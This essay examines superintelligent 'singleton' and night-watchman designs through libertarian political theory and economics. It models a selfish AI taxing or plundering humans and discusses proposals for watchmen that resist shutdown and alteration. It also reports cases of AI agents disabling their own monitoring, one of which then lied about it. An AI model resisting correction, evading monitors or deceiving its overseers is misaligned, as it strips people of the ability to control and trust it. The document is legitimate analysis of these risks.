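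Much of this disagreement is about how much computing it takes to watch someone. If watching a mind takes as much computing as the mind uses, half of society's computing goes to watching. If it takes a hundredth as much, about 1% does. Stored results would help the Sysop more with familiar machines than with people, who can use those machines in new ways and make plans together that none of them could have made alone.

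Sandberg also thought that some threats might be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could show whether they were dangerous. The Sysop would then have to confine people to a limited range of technologies or accept some risks it couldn't assess. Atkins asked for an example and suggested that the Sysop could simulate anything it met.

Computer science offers something close to an example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. For similar reasons, no method can always determine whether a program will ever do some particular harmful thing. Simulating a program doesn't solve this, because one that has run harmlessly for a million steps may do harm on the next.

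But a protector doesn't always need to predict a harm to prevent it. An ordinary operating system can't predict whether a program will try to read another user's files, but it can refuse the request when it comes. A Sysop could likewise block any harm that needed its cooperation at the last moment. It couldn't block an experiment that went wrong in a way nobody had imagined, so Sandberg was right that some risk would remain. His preference for a world in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures assumes that people survive the disasters.

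Hayek's argument therefore applies mainly to a singleton that plans. A planner must know how much of one thing each person would give up for another, whereas a singleton that only keeps the peace must know when someone is about to use force and can usually ignore people's preferences. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since recognising fraud or consent takes a good deal of local knowledge. A singleton that decided which kinds of mind could multiply, as Bostrom suggests one might, would also be planning. But a libertarian who objects to a singleton that only keeps the peace will need an argument beyond Hayek's.

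### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asks why bandits sometimes turn into kings. He compares a land of roving bandits with one that has a single "stationary bandit". Roving bandits take everything they find, so people stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and drives out the others does better by taking only part of what people produce each year. He also gains by keeping order and providing other public goods, because his subjects then produce more.

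Suppose people produce less as taxes rise, so that their output is 1 − t at a tax rate of t. The ruler's revenue is then t × (1 − t), which is 0.24 at a rate of 40%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.24 at 60%. A ruler who only collects taxes will therefore choose 50%, even if he cares nothing for his subjects.

Now suppose the ruler also owns a quarter of what is left after tax. His income is t(1 − t) + ¼(1 − t)², which is highest when t is 33%. He taxes less because a high tax also shrinks his own quarter of the economy. Olson calls a stake of this kind an encompassing interest. The table shows what happens as the stake grows.

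| Ruler's share of what is left after tax | Tax rate the ruler chooses | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A quarter | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nine-tenths | 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Olson used this reasoning to argue that a self-interested majority would tax less than a dictator, because its members earn so much of the country's income themselves, as Eli Dourado's blog post *An Olsonian puzzle* explains. But in the last row, everyone else is worse off than under the pure tax collector, even though the ruler charges no tax. An encompassing interest gives a ruler a reason to want a rich economy, but other people benefit only to the extent that they own some of it. A singleton whose machines did most of the work would be close to that last row.

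Olson adds that a ruler gains by confiscating whatever he can if he expects to lose power soon. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow doesn't have this incentive. On this theory, the complete security that worried Locke and Acton makes a ruler moderate.

Leopold's rule in the Congo is a problem for Olson's theory, because Leopold faced little competition there and still ruined the country. Olson's defenders could answer that wild rubber would lose much of its value once plantations elsewhere began producing, so Leopold had reason to take it quickly. That is plausible, but it means a secure ruler may still plunder anything that won't stay valuable for long.

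### Thompson's selfish superintelligence

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this reasoning to AI in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson starts with a world in which people are fairly strong, then considers worlds in which they are weaker.

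At first, a human government can still punish the AI. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it. It buys the zinc if people would carry out the punishment, which they will do only if punishing the AI harms them less than putting up with the theft.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. If the AI steals everything, they leave permanently, so a patient AI takes only part of what they have. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

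Then people have nowhere to go, and the AI is a singleton in all but name. Suppose that stealing everything would bring it 10 units this year but leave people so poor and discouraged that it could take only 2 a year afterwards. A moderate tax would bring in 6 every year. Write δ for the value the AI puts on a unit next year compared with a unit now. It prefers the tax if

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. An AI that values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's will tax people and let them go on working.

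In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If the promised zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

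Thompson concludes that an AI would engage in full-scale plunder only if people could neither punish it nor leave, and the AI was also impatient. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it could keep backups of itself and live indefinitely.

A long life doesn't guarantee patience, though. An AI that could double its resources every year would value a unit now as much as two units next year, so its δ would be 0.5. If it could quadruple them, its δ would be 0.25, and in the example above it would steal everything. A superintelligence might therefore be most dangerous in its early years, because returns on investment are highest then.

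The bleakest case also turns out strangely well for the people in it. They end up selling their zinc at full value, while the trapped population pays tax forever. The difference arises because Thompson lets people refuse to produce in the bleakest case but gives the trapped population no choices. He also doesn't let the AI force anyone to work, whereas real slave-owners and Leopold's agents threatened people until they produced a surplus.

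### When human work adds nothing

The argument depends on people producing something the ruler wants. Suppose human labour becomes worthless to the AI. It can take people's land and metal now, worth 10, but will get nothing from them later whatever it does. The condition for restraint becomes δ × 10 ≥ 10, which fails for any AI that values the future even slightly less than the present. If the AI could also use the land better than its owners do, it would gain more every year by evicting them. Patience would not then protect people, because a more patient AI would care more about those extra gains.

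Thompson expects human labour to keep some value because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 in legal fees by doing them herself, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, a superintelligence might pay people to look after its computers because it had better uses for its own processing power.

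Whether an AI would hire people depends on what it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. If a field could either grow food for one worker or hold solar panels worth ten times what that worker produces, a selfish AI would want the field for the panels. People could refuse to sell it only as long as something protected their ownership, and nothing does in this part of the argument.

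Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but if they have nothing the AI wants, it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### Whether gentle farming is freedom

Suppose instead that human work stays valuable, the AI is patient, and people live under a moderate tax with good order and good roads. Thompson acknowledges that this amounts to slavery. He says an AI that enslaved people would become a "rational slave-owner" and would provide food, education and medical care where these raised output. He thinks its self-interest would protect people from pointless cruelty.

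A libertarian who measures freedom by the amount of interference has to admit that such a life might compare well with many lives today. The ruler with a quarter share takes 33%, less than the three-sevenths that the master takes in Nozick's *Tale of the Slave*. But Nozick's point was that a modest demand for money doesn't make a slave free. The AI also treats people's labour as its own property, which self-ownership rules out. A republican would easily conclude that these people are unfree, because the AI could change its terms whenever its calculations changed.

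The protection also covers only what is profitable. An AI with Thompson's motives would have no reason to support people too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others work less. It would allow free speech among engineers if that improved their designs, and might forbid a religion that took up too many working days. Its incentives would prevent cruelty only when cruelty was unprofitable, and forced labour has often been profitable. The incentive argument therefore gives a reason to expect people to survive under a selfish ruler in some circumstances, but very little reason to expect them to be free.

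### Law among many AIs

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs will share their values. He compares choosing future AIs to choosing a foreign country to retire to. Most people would care much more about low prices and safety from theft than about how the locals answer surveys about values. Similarly, people who could no longer compete with machines could live well on their savings if the machines respected property.

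In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson doesn't deny that robots could be dangerous. He recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions to keep the peace. AIs would then have trouble robbing humans without damaging the law that protects AIs from one another. Guive Assadi argues similarly in *The case for AI property rights* that once owners see someone get away with expropriation, each has to fear being next, even if the first victims were easy to rob.

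This is a sensible hope, but people have often robbed outsiders without much frightening one another. Settlers in North America took land from its native peoples for centuries while their own courts protected settlers' farms. AIs might just as easily treat humans as a separate case. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture on AI and law, argues in its abstract that people value general rules partly because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Anyone who had no savings when superintelligence arrived would also have nothing for Hanson's law to protect.

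Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AIs a stake in peace. At present an AI can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner may switch it off. If its goals differ from its owner's, each side has reason to attack before the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, with the human payoff first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
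| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for some computing time. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. Peace becomes the best outcome for both, though each side must still expect the other to keep the peace.

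This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If each deal is instead worth δ times as much as the one before, with δ slightly below 1, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day this isn't too demanding, but an AI would meet it only if it valued next year's gains at no less than about 80% of today's.

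A more serious limit is the AI's power. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If instead the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1%, the AI can expect about 98% and humans about 1%, so the AI would leave humans at most about 2% in a peaceful division. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could win with trivial losses and did not need human work would have no reason to cooperate.

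Contracts and property could therefore restrain AIs before one became a singleton, but probably not afterwards. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their affairs fully private, because any of these could upset the balance. Somebody would have to enforce those limits on every AI in the world.

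## A singleton limited to keeping the peace

A singleton limited to keeping the peace would be a supreme power that stops people and machines from attacking one another and does nothing else. The idea attracts people who fear both chaos and rulers, because it seems to keep the protection a singleton could give without the interference. Libertarians already have a theory of such a power on a smaller scale in Robert Nozick's account of the minimal state.

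### How Nozick gets from anarchy to a state

Individualist anarchists object to even the smallest state because it forbids people to enforce their own rights and makes some people pay for the protection of others. In the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tries to show that a state could still arise without violating anyone's rights. He starts with people who have no government, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

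1. People pay firms to protect them, catch thieves and settle disputes.
2. When customers of two firms quarrel, the firms fight or agree on a judge. If one firm keeps winning, the loser's customers switch to it. If neither can win, both accept the same court and become parts of one system. Either way, one agency comes to dominate each area.
3. A few independents go on enforcing their own rights. The dominant agency stops them from punishing its customers by methods it thinks unreliable, since they might punish the innocent.
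4. This leaves the independents less able to protect themselves, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest kind is usually to protect them against its own customers.

The agency now has an effective monopoly on force and protects almost everybody in its area, which makes it a minimal state. Nobody planned this outcome, and if the argument works, it came about without violating anyone's rights.

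The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Nozick compares the independents to an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. He may never have hurt anyone, so the people the ban makes safer should compensate him for what he loses. If taxis cost him $5,000 a year and a car would have cost $4,000, they owe him about $1,000. They owe nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, because banning that takes away no ordinary part of life.

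Many anarchists were unconvinced. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian who wanted no state at all, replied in 1977 that no actual state had begun in this way. He also thought that if risk justifies a ban, the ban should apply first to an agency with a monopoly on force, because it poses the greatest risk. And some independents might value their independence more than any amount of protection, so protection wouldn't compensate them.

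### Whether a superintelligence could arise the same way

Suppose one company's AI is the best at stopping cyberattacks and spotting engineered viruses. Households buy its services, then firms, then governments, and each new customer gives it more places to watch from. Its rivals go out of business. Eventually it protects most of the world and forbids anyone else to run a superintelligence that it considers unsafe. Until it imposes that ban, it uses force only against people who attack its customers.

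Conquest would be a very different route to such a singleton. In September 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote to the Extropians list about Zyvex, an American company that hoped to build machines out of individual molecules. He said that if Zyvex succeeded, it should conquer the world at once to stop anyone else from getting the technology, and that somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. His opponent replied that his greatest fear about the future was people who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from "bad guys". Under Nozick's theory, the critic is right to object, because disarming people who have neither attacked nor endangered anyone violates their rights, however good the conqueror's intentions are.

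The peaceful company does better, and could easily pass part of the compensation test because it could afford to protect everyone for free. It would owe nothing to people whom it stopped from building a reckless superintelligence, since they would be in much the same position as the man with the revolver.

An army, or an AI of one's own, protects its owner from everybody, including the dominant agency. If the agency takes it away, the owner can no longer resist the agency, and more protection from the agency doesn't make up for that. Nozick's independents lose something similar, but their agency employs human guards and needs paying customers, who could in principle leave it for a new firm. A superintelligent singleton could prevent any new firm from threatening it. To compensate people for their loss, it would have to give them some power over itself that it couldn't take back, and it would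 then no longer be supreme.

The third step also permits a lot, because Nozick lets the agency judge whether other people's methods are reliable enough. Probably no human court would meet a superintelligence's standards, since juries convict innocent people and witnesses misremember. The machine could therefore overrule any court whose verdicts affected one of its customers. As long as it paid compensation, a power that began by guarding against viruses would end up running the world's justice system without breaking any of Nozick's rules.

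### From nanarchy to the AI Nanny

The Extropians had a word for government by machines, "nanarchy", before most of them had heard of Sysop. Nanotechnology Now's undated *Nanotechnology Glossary N* credits the word to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without any human control. The similar word "nanarchist" dates from October 1991 and means nearly the opposite, someone who evades government control to use nanotechnology. In August 2001, a member of the Extropians' list remarked that an article on nanarchy in the magazine *Extropy* had already covered much of the argument about the Sysop.

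*Nanarchy* (Miller, 2001), a definition in Anders Sandberg's dictionary of transhumanist terms, adds that the machines enforce certain policies and block every attempt to overthrow or reprogram them "outside of allowed channels". Nobody could bribe such a police force or order it to arrest an opponent, but nobody could persuade it to show mercy either. People would have to make all the political decisions before the machines started work, when they chose the policies and the allowed channels.

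Yudkowsky described his Sysop, a nanarchy with a mind, as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would control all the matter in the solar system and do whatever people asked, unless they asked it to kill someone, upgrade someone's mind against their will, or take more than a fair share of resources. People who hated the feeling of interference could have an invisible interface. They could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted only to show that a machine could be all-powerful without being intrusive.

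The Sysop would make crimes impossible, whereas ordinary law threatens to punish people afterwards. A member of the Extropians list posting as Reason objected that this was not a free society and sounded like central planning. He expected people to keep protecting themselves from one another with better and better tools. Atkins answered that everyone under the Sysop would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE", except to interfere with people who didn't want it. Sandberg wrote that "stable states are dead states" in reply to the wish for a stable arrangement.

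Atkins is right that nobody needs the freedom to burn down a neighbour's house, but people have sometimes needed to break a law that was wrong about who was harming whom. Under US law in the 1850s, anyone who hid a runaway slave was keeping an owner from his property. Many people hid runaways anyway, and a Sysop that enforced those laws would have stopped all of them.

The Sysop's job was also wider than keeping the peace. When Yudkowsky had to sum up friendliness quickly, he spoke of eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and of those four only coercion is aggression. Jeff Bone, writing on another mailing list in December 2001, recalled an actuary's estimate that people freed from disease, old age and violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would kill them. A machine that tried to remove every involuntary risk would therefore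 always have a reason to intervene. Bone thought that safety always requires giving up some liberty and that "safe" is a subjective judgement, so it might be dangerous to ask a superintelligence to provide safety. Atkins had suggested that when the Sysop couldn't protect people, it would tell them so and let them decide what to do. That rule is sensible, but it would be better if it also let people decide about the risks the Sysop could remove.

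Bostrom's almost undetectable singleton looks closer to a night-watchman, since it might only guarantee security and perform a few other minimal tasks. But Bostrom also suggests that it might deliberately breed more variety into its population if this helped it reach its goals, which is not a night-watchman's job. Being undetectable is also a doubtful virtue, because people who never noticed the singleton at work couldn't tell how many rules it was enforcing.

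The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the broadest of these proposals in a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* His AI Nanny would be somewhat cleverer than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies and work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Goertzel wanted it to be strongly reluctant to change its own goals or to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The time limit is the most attractive part for anyone worried about lock-in, but it would transfer power to another machine rather than to people.

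### Two recent night-watchmen

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted by an alignment researcher in 2025, borrows Nozick's phrase. It assumes that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and that developers have largely solved alignment. It proposes that the two countries, and perhaps others, stop racing, agree on a written list of duties, build one superintelligence to carry them out, and let each other inspect the training for hidden loyalties. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

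The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the attack couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. The list then goes on. The watchman would:

- watch the world closely enough to catch threats, though no more closely than it had to;
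- block or audit any AI that might rival it, while improving itself so that it could safely let others become more capable;
- resist being shut down or altered, except by the agreed procedure;
- stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early;
- prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent;
- prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations.

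Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule wouldn't name any country, because the United States and China may not be major powers in a hundred years. A panel of people or AIs could decide unclear cases. Alternatively, the watchman could work out what a fair bargain among the powers would be, weighted by how much power each has.

A consensus rule gives each major power a veto. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of favouring some reform, the reform would pass only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone, possibly the watchman, would also have to decide which countries were major powers in a world where none of them could win a war.

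The author offers several looser versions. Separate systems could deal with viruses, dangerous AI and diplomacy. One system could choose an action, a second could check that it was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. The watchman could rely on persuasion instead of force. Or China could build a watchman to oversee the United States and its allies, while an American one oversaw everyone else. That last version isn't a singleton, and the author leaves open what would happen if the two watchmen disagreed.

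Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) applies the idea to space, where a distant government couldn't punish anyone in time. News of a conquered galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours. So every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent watchman. The watchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself.

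These watchmen would enforce a short universal code that forbids seizing other people's resources, risking the destruction of the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. In all other matters the colonists would govern themselves. A watchman could also enforce contracts between star systems for people who wanted that, and might collect taxes for shared projects. New rules would come from some legitimate authority, perhaps a vote of everyone. The watchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for their inhabitants to harm one another.

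### How the duties grow

| Design | What it is mainly for | What it does beyond a minimal state | How its rule can change or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Preventing coercion | Controls all matter, shares out resources and grants requests | The machine decides |
| AI Nanny | Holding back dangerous technology | Works to end disease, death and shortages | It hands over to a cleverer AI within 200 years |
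| 2025 night-watchman | Preventing wars and mass killing | Blocks rival AIs, early claims to space, lock-in and extortion | Consensus of the major powers |
| Watchman on every probe | Enforcing a short universal code | Audits computers and industry, limits travel and may collect taxes | Votes or another legitimate authority; may switch itself off |

Some of this growth is optional, and a stricter designer could cut it, but the rest follows from the job. A narrow purpose can limit what a singleton does with its power but hardly reduces the power it needs. Suppose a superintelligence's only duty is to stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus. It has to monitor every laboratory that could make one, and prevent anyone from reprogramming it or building an AI that could disable its surveillance. As other people's technology improves, it has to improve too, which takes computers and energy.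 This one duty therefore requires surveillance, a monopoly, self-preservation and a growing share of the world's resources.

Nozick's state also has to protect its monopoly on force, for instance by breaking up private armies. A private army is visibly a threat, but an AI research project may be peaceful and useful until it could overpower the watchman. Blocking the project means using force against people who haven't attacked anyone. A follower of Nozick could defend this as a ban on a risky activity, with compensation for those it disadvantages.

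Surveillance might be less threatening if a machine did it. One commenter on the 2025 proposal noted that human inspectors can't forget what they see, so a search for weapons also reveals affairs, illnesses and political opinions. An AI inspector could search a building, report only whether it had found a self-replicating weapon, and forget everything else. Another commenter replied that people would have little reason to believe the AI did only this, and that any government would be tempted to use the same access for something else. Forethought expects that its own watchmen would need to see perhaps every large industrial site in each star system.

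The freeze on space claims is the hardest addition for a libertarian to accept, because sending a probe to an empty star attacks nobody. The 2025 author defends it with a story in which England, in 1700, gives the other powers all its land in Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by that deal, since the negotiators had no idea what they were giving away and couldn't speak for later generations. A commenter thought the story showed that the freeze was unnecessary, because later governments would ignore such a treaty, as most of Europe ignored the 1494 treaty dividing the world between Spain and Portugal. But ignoring the treaty works only if later governments can still reach the galaxy. A better argument for the freeze comes from Nozick, who held that people may take unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off. A race in which the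 fastest probe takes everything could easily break that condition.

The rule against extortion affects more of ordinary life. One example is an American government that threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a treaty. Publishing the drawings is lawful in the United States, so the watchman would be forbidding a threat to do something lawful. Libertarians have never agreed on whether such threats should be allowed. Rothbard thought blackmail should be legal because the threatened act is lawful, while Nozick thought a state could forbid it. A watchman would have to choose one of these positions and enforce it everywhere.

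### Who counts as the aggressor

Not everybody could accept the rule "stop whoever attacks first", because people can disagree about who the attacker is. In the dispute over Taiwan, for example, China's government regards the island as part of China, while Taiwan has its own elected government and army. Suppose Chinese police sail to Taiwan to arrest a politician and fire no shots. Taiwan's forces shoot at the ship, and the US Navy comes to help them.

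If Taiwan is part of China, the police were doing their job, the Taiwanese gunners are rebels, and the Americans are invading. Tian (2023) makes the last point in the title of *Quite Simply, a US Military Intervention over Taiwan would Violate International Law*. If Taiwan is a separate country, the police ship was the attacker, and the Taiwanese and Americans were acting in defence. Kastner, in *Taiwan Says We'll Shoot at Intruding Forces*, reports that Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, would count any intrusion by Chinese aircraft or ships as a first strike, even if they hadn't fired.

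The watchman has to know who the waters around Taiwan belong to before it can identify the aggressor. Closer observation wouldn't settle this, because both sides may agree about every ship's movements. Doing nothing would favour the stronger side. A rule against firing first would favour China, which could surround the island without firing a shot, while a rule against crossing the present line would favour Taiwan, since it would make the island's separation permanent in practice.

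Lawyers have faced the same problem. The definition of aggression that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1974 treated the first use of armed force as initial evidence of aggression but let the Security Council weigh other circumstances. Its drafters added that their use of the word "state" didn't settle which governments other countries should recognise, a question they could leave open because they weren't building a machine to enforce the definition.

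The night-watchman proposal suggests that the major powers could settle this difficulty in advance, perhaps by allowing China an exception for Taiwan in return for its signature. It calls this sad but possibly necessary, and compares it to the compromises behind the US Constitution. The comparison is more troubling than intended, because one of those compromises stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the Constitution barred amendments to that clause until then. The states got their union, and enslaved people, who had no part in the negotiations, suffered for it. Taiwan's 23 million people would be in a similar position, since a bargain weighted by power would give them very little say.

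A watchman that prevents invasions would also protect governments that oppress their own citizens. In the late 1970s the Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians, and the killing stopped when Vietnam invaded and overthrew them. The watchman would have turned the Vietnamese army back. The 2025 version would also have had to stop the genocide, so in that case it might have done better than Vietnam. But many governments imprison and torture people without committing genocide, and the watchman would protect those governments from foreign armies without helping their prisoners. If the prisoners' region tried to secede, the watchman would have to decide whether the government's soldiers were invaders.

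A singleton that protects states' borders is very different from Nozick's agency, which protects individual customers. To someone who believes in self-ownership, a dictator has no right to rule anybody, so protecting the dictator's borders protects no one's rights. A singleton that protected individuals would avoid this objection, but it would have to police every prison and family on Earth, and would no longer be minimal in any useful sense.

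A singleton that policed individuals rather than states would still have to define aggression. One commenter asked whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had long made the same point against libertarians. If someone pitches a tent in a large private garden and the police drag them out, only the police have used force, and libertarians call the camper the aggressor because they have already decided who owns the garden. A Sysop would therefore need a complete theory of property before it could block anything as an "illegal operation".

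Many cases would still be clear. Almost everyone would count the release of a deadly virus as aggression, whatever they think about Taiwan or gardens. A singleton that only stopped such acts would be far easier to agree on than one that kept the peace in general, and some commenters preferred it for this reason.

### What would have to be guaranteed

Limiting a singleton to a list of duties protects freedom only if the machine keeps to the list. Forethought writes that nobody should trust any present government with the surveillance Forethought's plan requires, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within exactly specified limits. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose its own plan.

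It also requires the watchmen to be literally 100% reliable. A billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would need 10¹⁵ watchmen. If one in a trillion failed, about a thousand systems would go unguarded, and under Forethought's worst assumptions, one of them could be enough to destroy everything.

Using several designs would reduce some risks and increase others. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw. With a single design, the chance that every colony has a flawed watchman is 1%. With 100 designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63%. Many designs are therefore better if a flawed watchman only oppresses its own colony, while a single design is better if one unguarded colony can destroy the rest. Forethought accepts that no approach can fully provide both kinds of safety.

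Mathematical proof could help guarantee that a singleton stays within its limits. Engineers can prove that a program never does a precisely defined thing, such as sending a message that isn't on a fixed list of alarms. But a proof is only as good as the definition it starts from, and nobody has a definition of "aggression" or "legitimate authority" that a proof could use. Proofs therefore suit a singleton that guards against a few physical dangers much better than one that has to judge political disputes such as the one over Taiwan.

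Engineers also cannot easily prove how the leading AI systems of 2026 will behave. The systems learn their behaviour from examples, and developers rely largely on testing to find out what the systems have learned. One commenter on the 2025 proposal doubted that a superintelligence trained to keep the peace could have no other values, because training a model on one narrow task can change its general character.

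Current evidence about such systems is not encouraging. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A night-watchman would have to be more capable than everyone else combined, so limited capability couldn't make it safe.

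In the same month, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had not found a satisfactory explanation. A watchman would have standing orders to defend itself against interference and might easily come to treat its human overseers as a source of it.

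Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape a model's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A watchman would spend most of its existence in situations that nobody could have included in its training, and the probes would take it further every year from the situations its training did cover.

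All this concerns systems that companies built for general work, and someone building a singleton only to keep the peace might use quite different methods. More capable AI might also help find a way to prove what a mind will do. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) accuses Yudkowsky of the same absolutism in once wanting one machine to control everything and now wanting no superintelligence at all. A simpler explanation for his change of mind is that the Sysop was a good idea only if somebody could make it friendly, and he no longer believes that anyone knows how.

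Without a guarantee, designers can try to make mistakes reversible, as the consensus rule and the option of retirement are meant to do. But a watchman that has gone wrong may refuse to retire, and it could cite its duty to resist unauthorised changes as the reason. If people keep a way to force it to retire, they can also remove it when it is working well, and anyone planning a war would have good reason to seize control of that process first.

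## Choice, exit and self-direction under a singleton

Even if a singleton kept to its limits and only prevented violence, its subjects would need rules about property, marriage, schools and much else, and they would disagree about what those rules should be. Libertarians often answer that people who disagree should be able to live apart, each group under its own rules.

### Many communities under one protector

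In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants can also create worlds, and anyone who prefers another world can move there. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving or creating a world takes no effort or resources in this model. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Nobody could keep a world in which everyone else was their servant, because the servants would leave.

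Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick's nearest equivalent is many voluntary communities under a minimal state that stops them from attacking one another and protects everyone's right to leave. He lists dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that even if it could, he thought society was too complicated for anyone to design an ideal one.

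The communities needn't be liberal or democratic. Nozick denies that people have a general right to a say in whatever affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but they don't get to vote on it. Similarly, someone who founds a private town on fairly acquired land doesn't owe its residents a vote. Their main protection against a bad founder is that they can leave.

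The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked out a more detailed version in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an undiscovered group of islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, lesbian separatists found another, and dieters found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts lying around. A united government, UniGov, bans war between them. It also has several other jobs:

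- It stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for instance by warming the climate.
- It keeps out broadcasts and goods that a community doesn't want.
- It gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and punishes anyone who tries to stop them.
- It makes every child attend a class about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It charges extra tax to people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

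Alexander says that UniGov does very little, but it does a good deal more than Nozick's state. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework amounts to a minimal state. Alexander's list suggests one reason to agree with Kukathas: protecting a right to leave may take much more government than protecting a right not to be attacked.

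### Whether people could really leave

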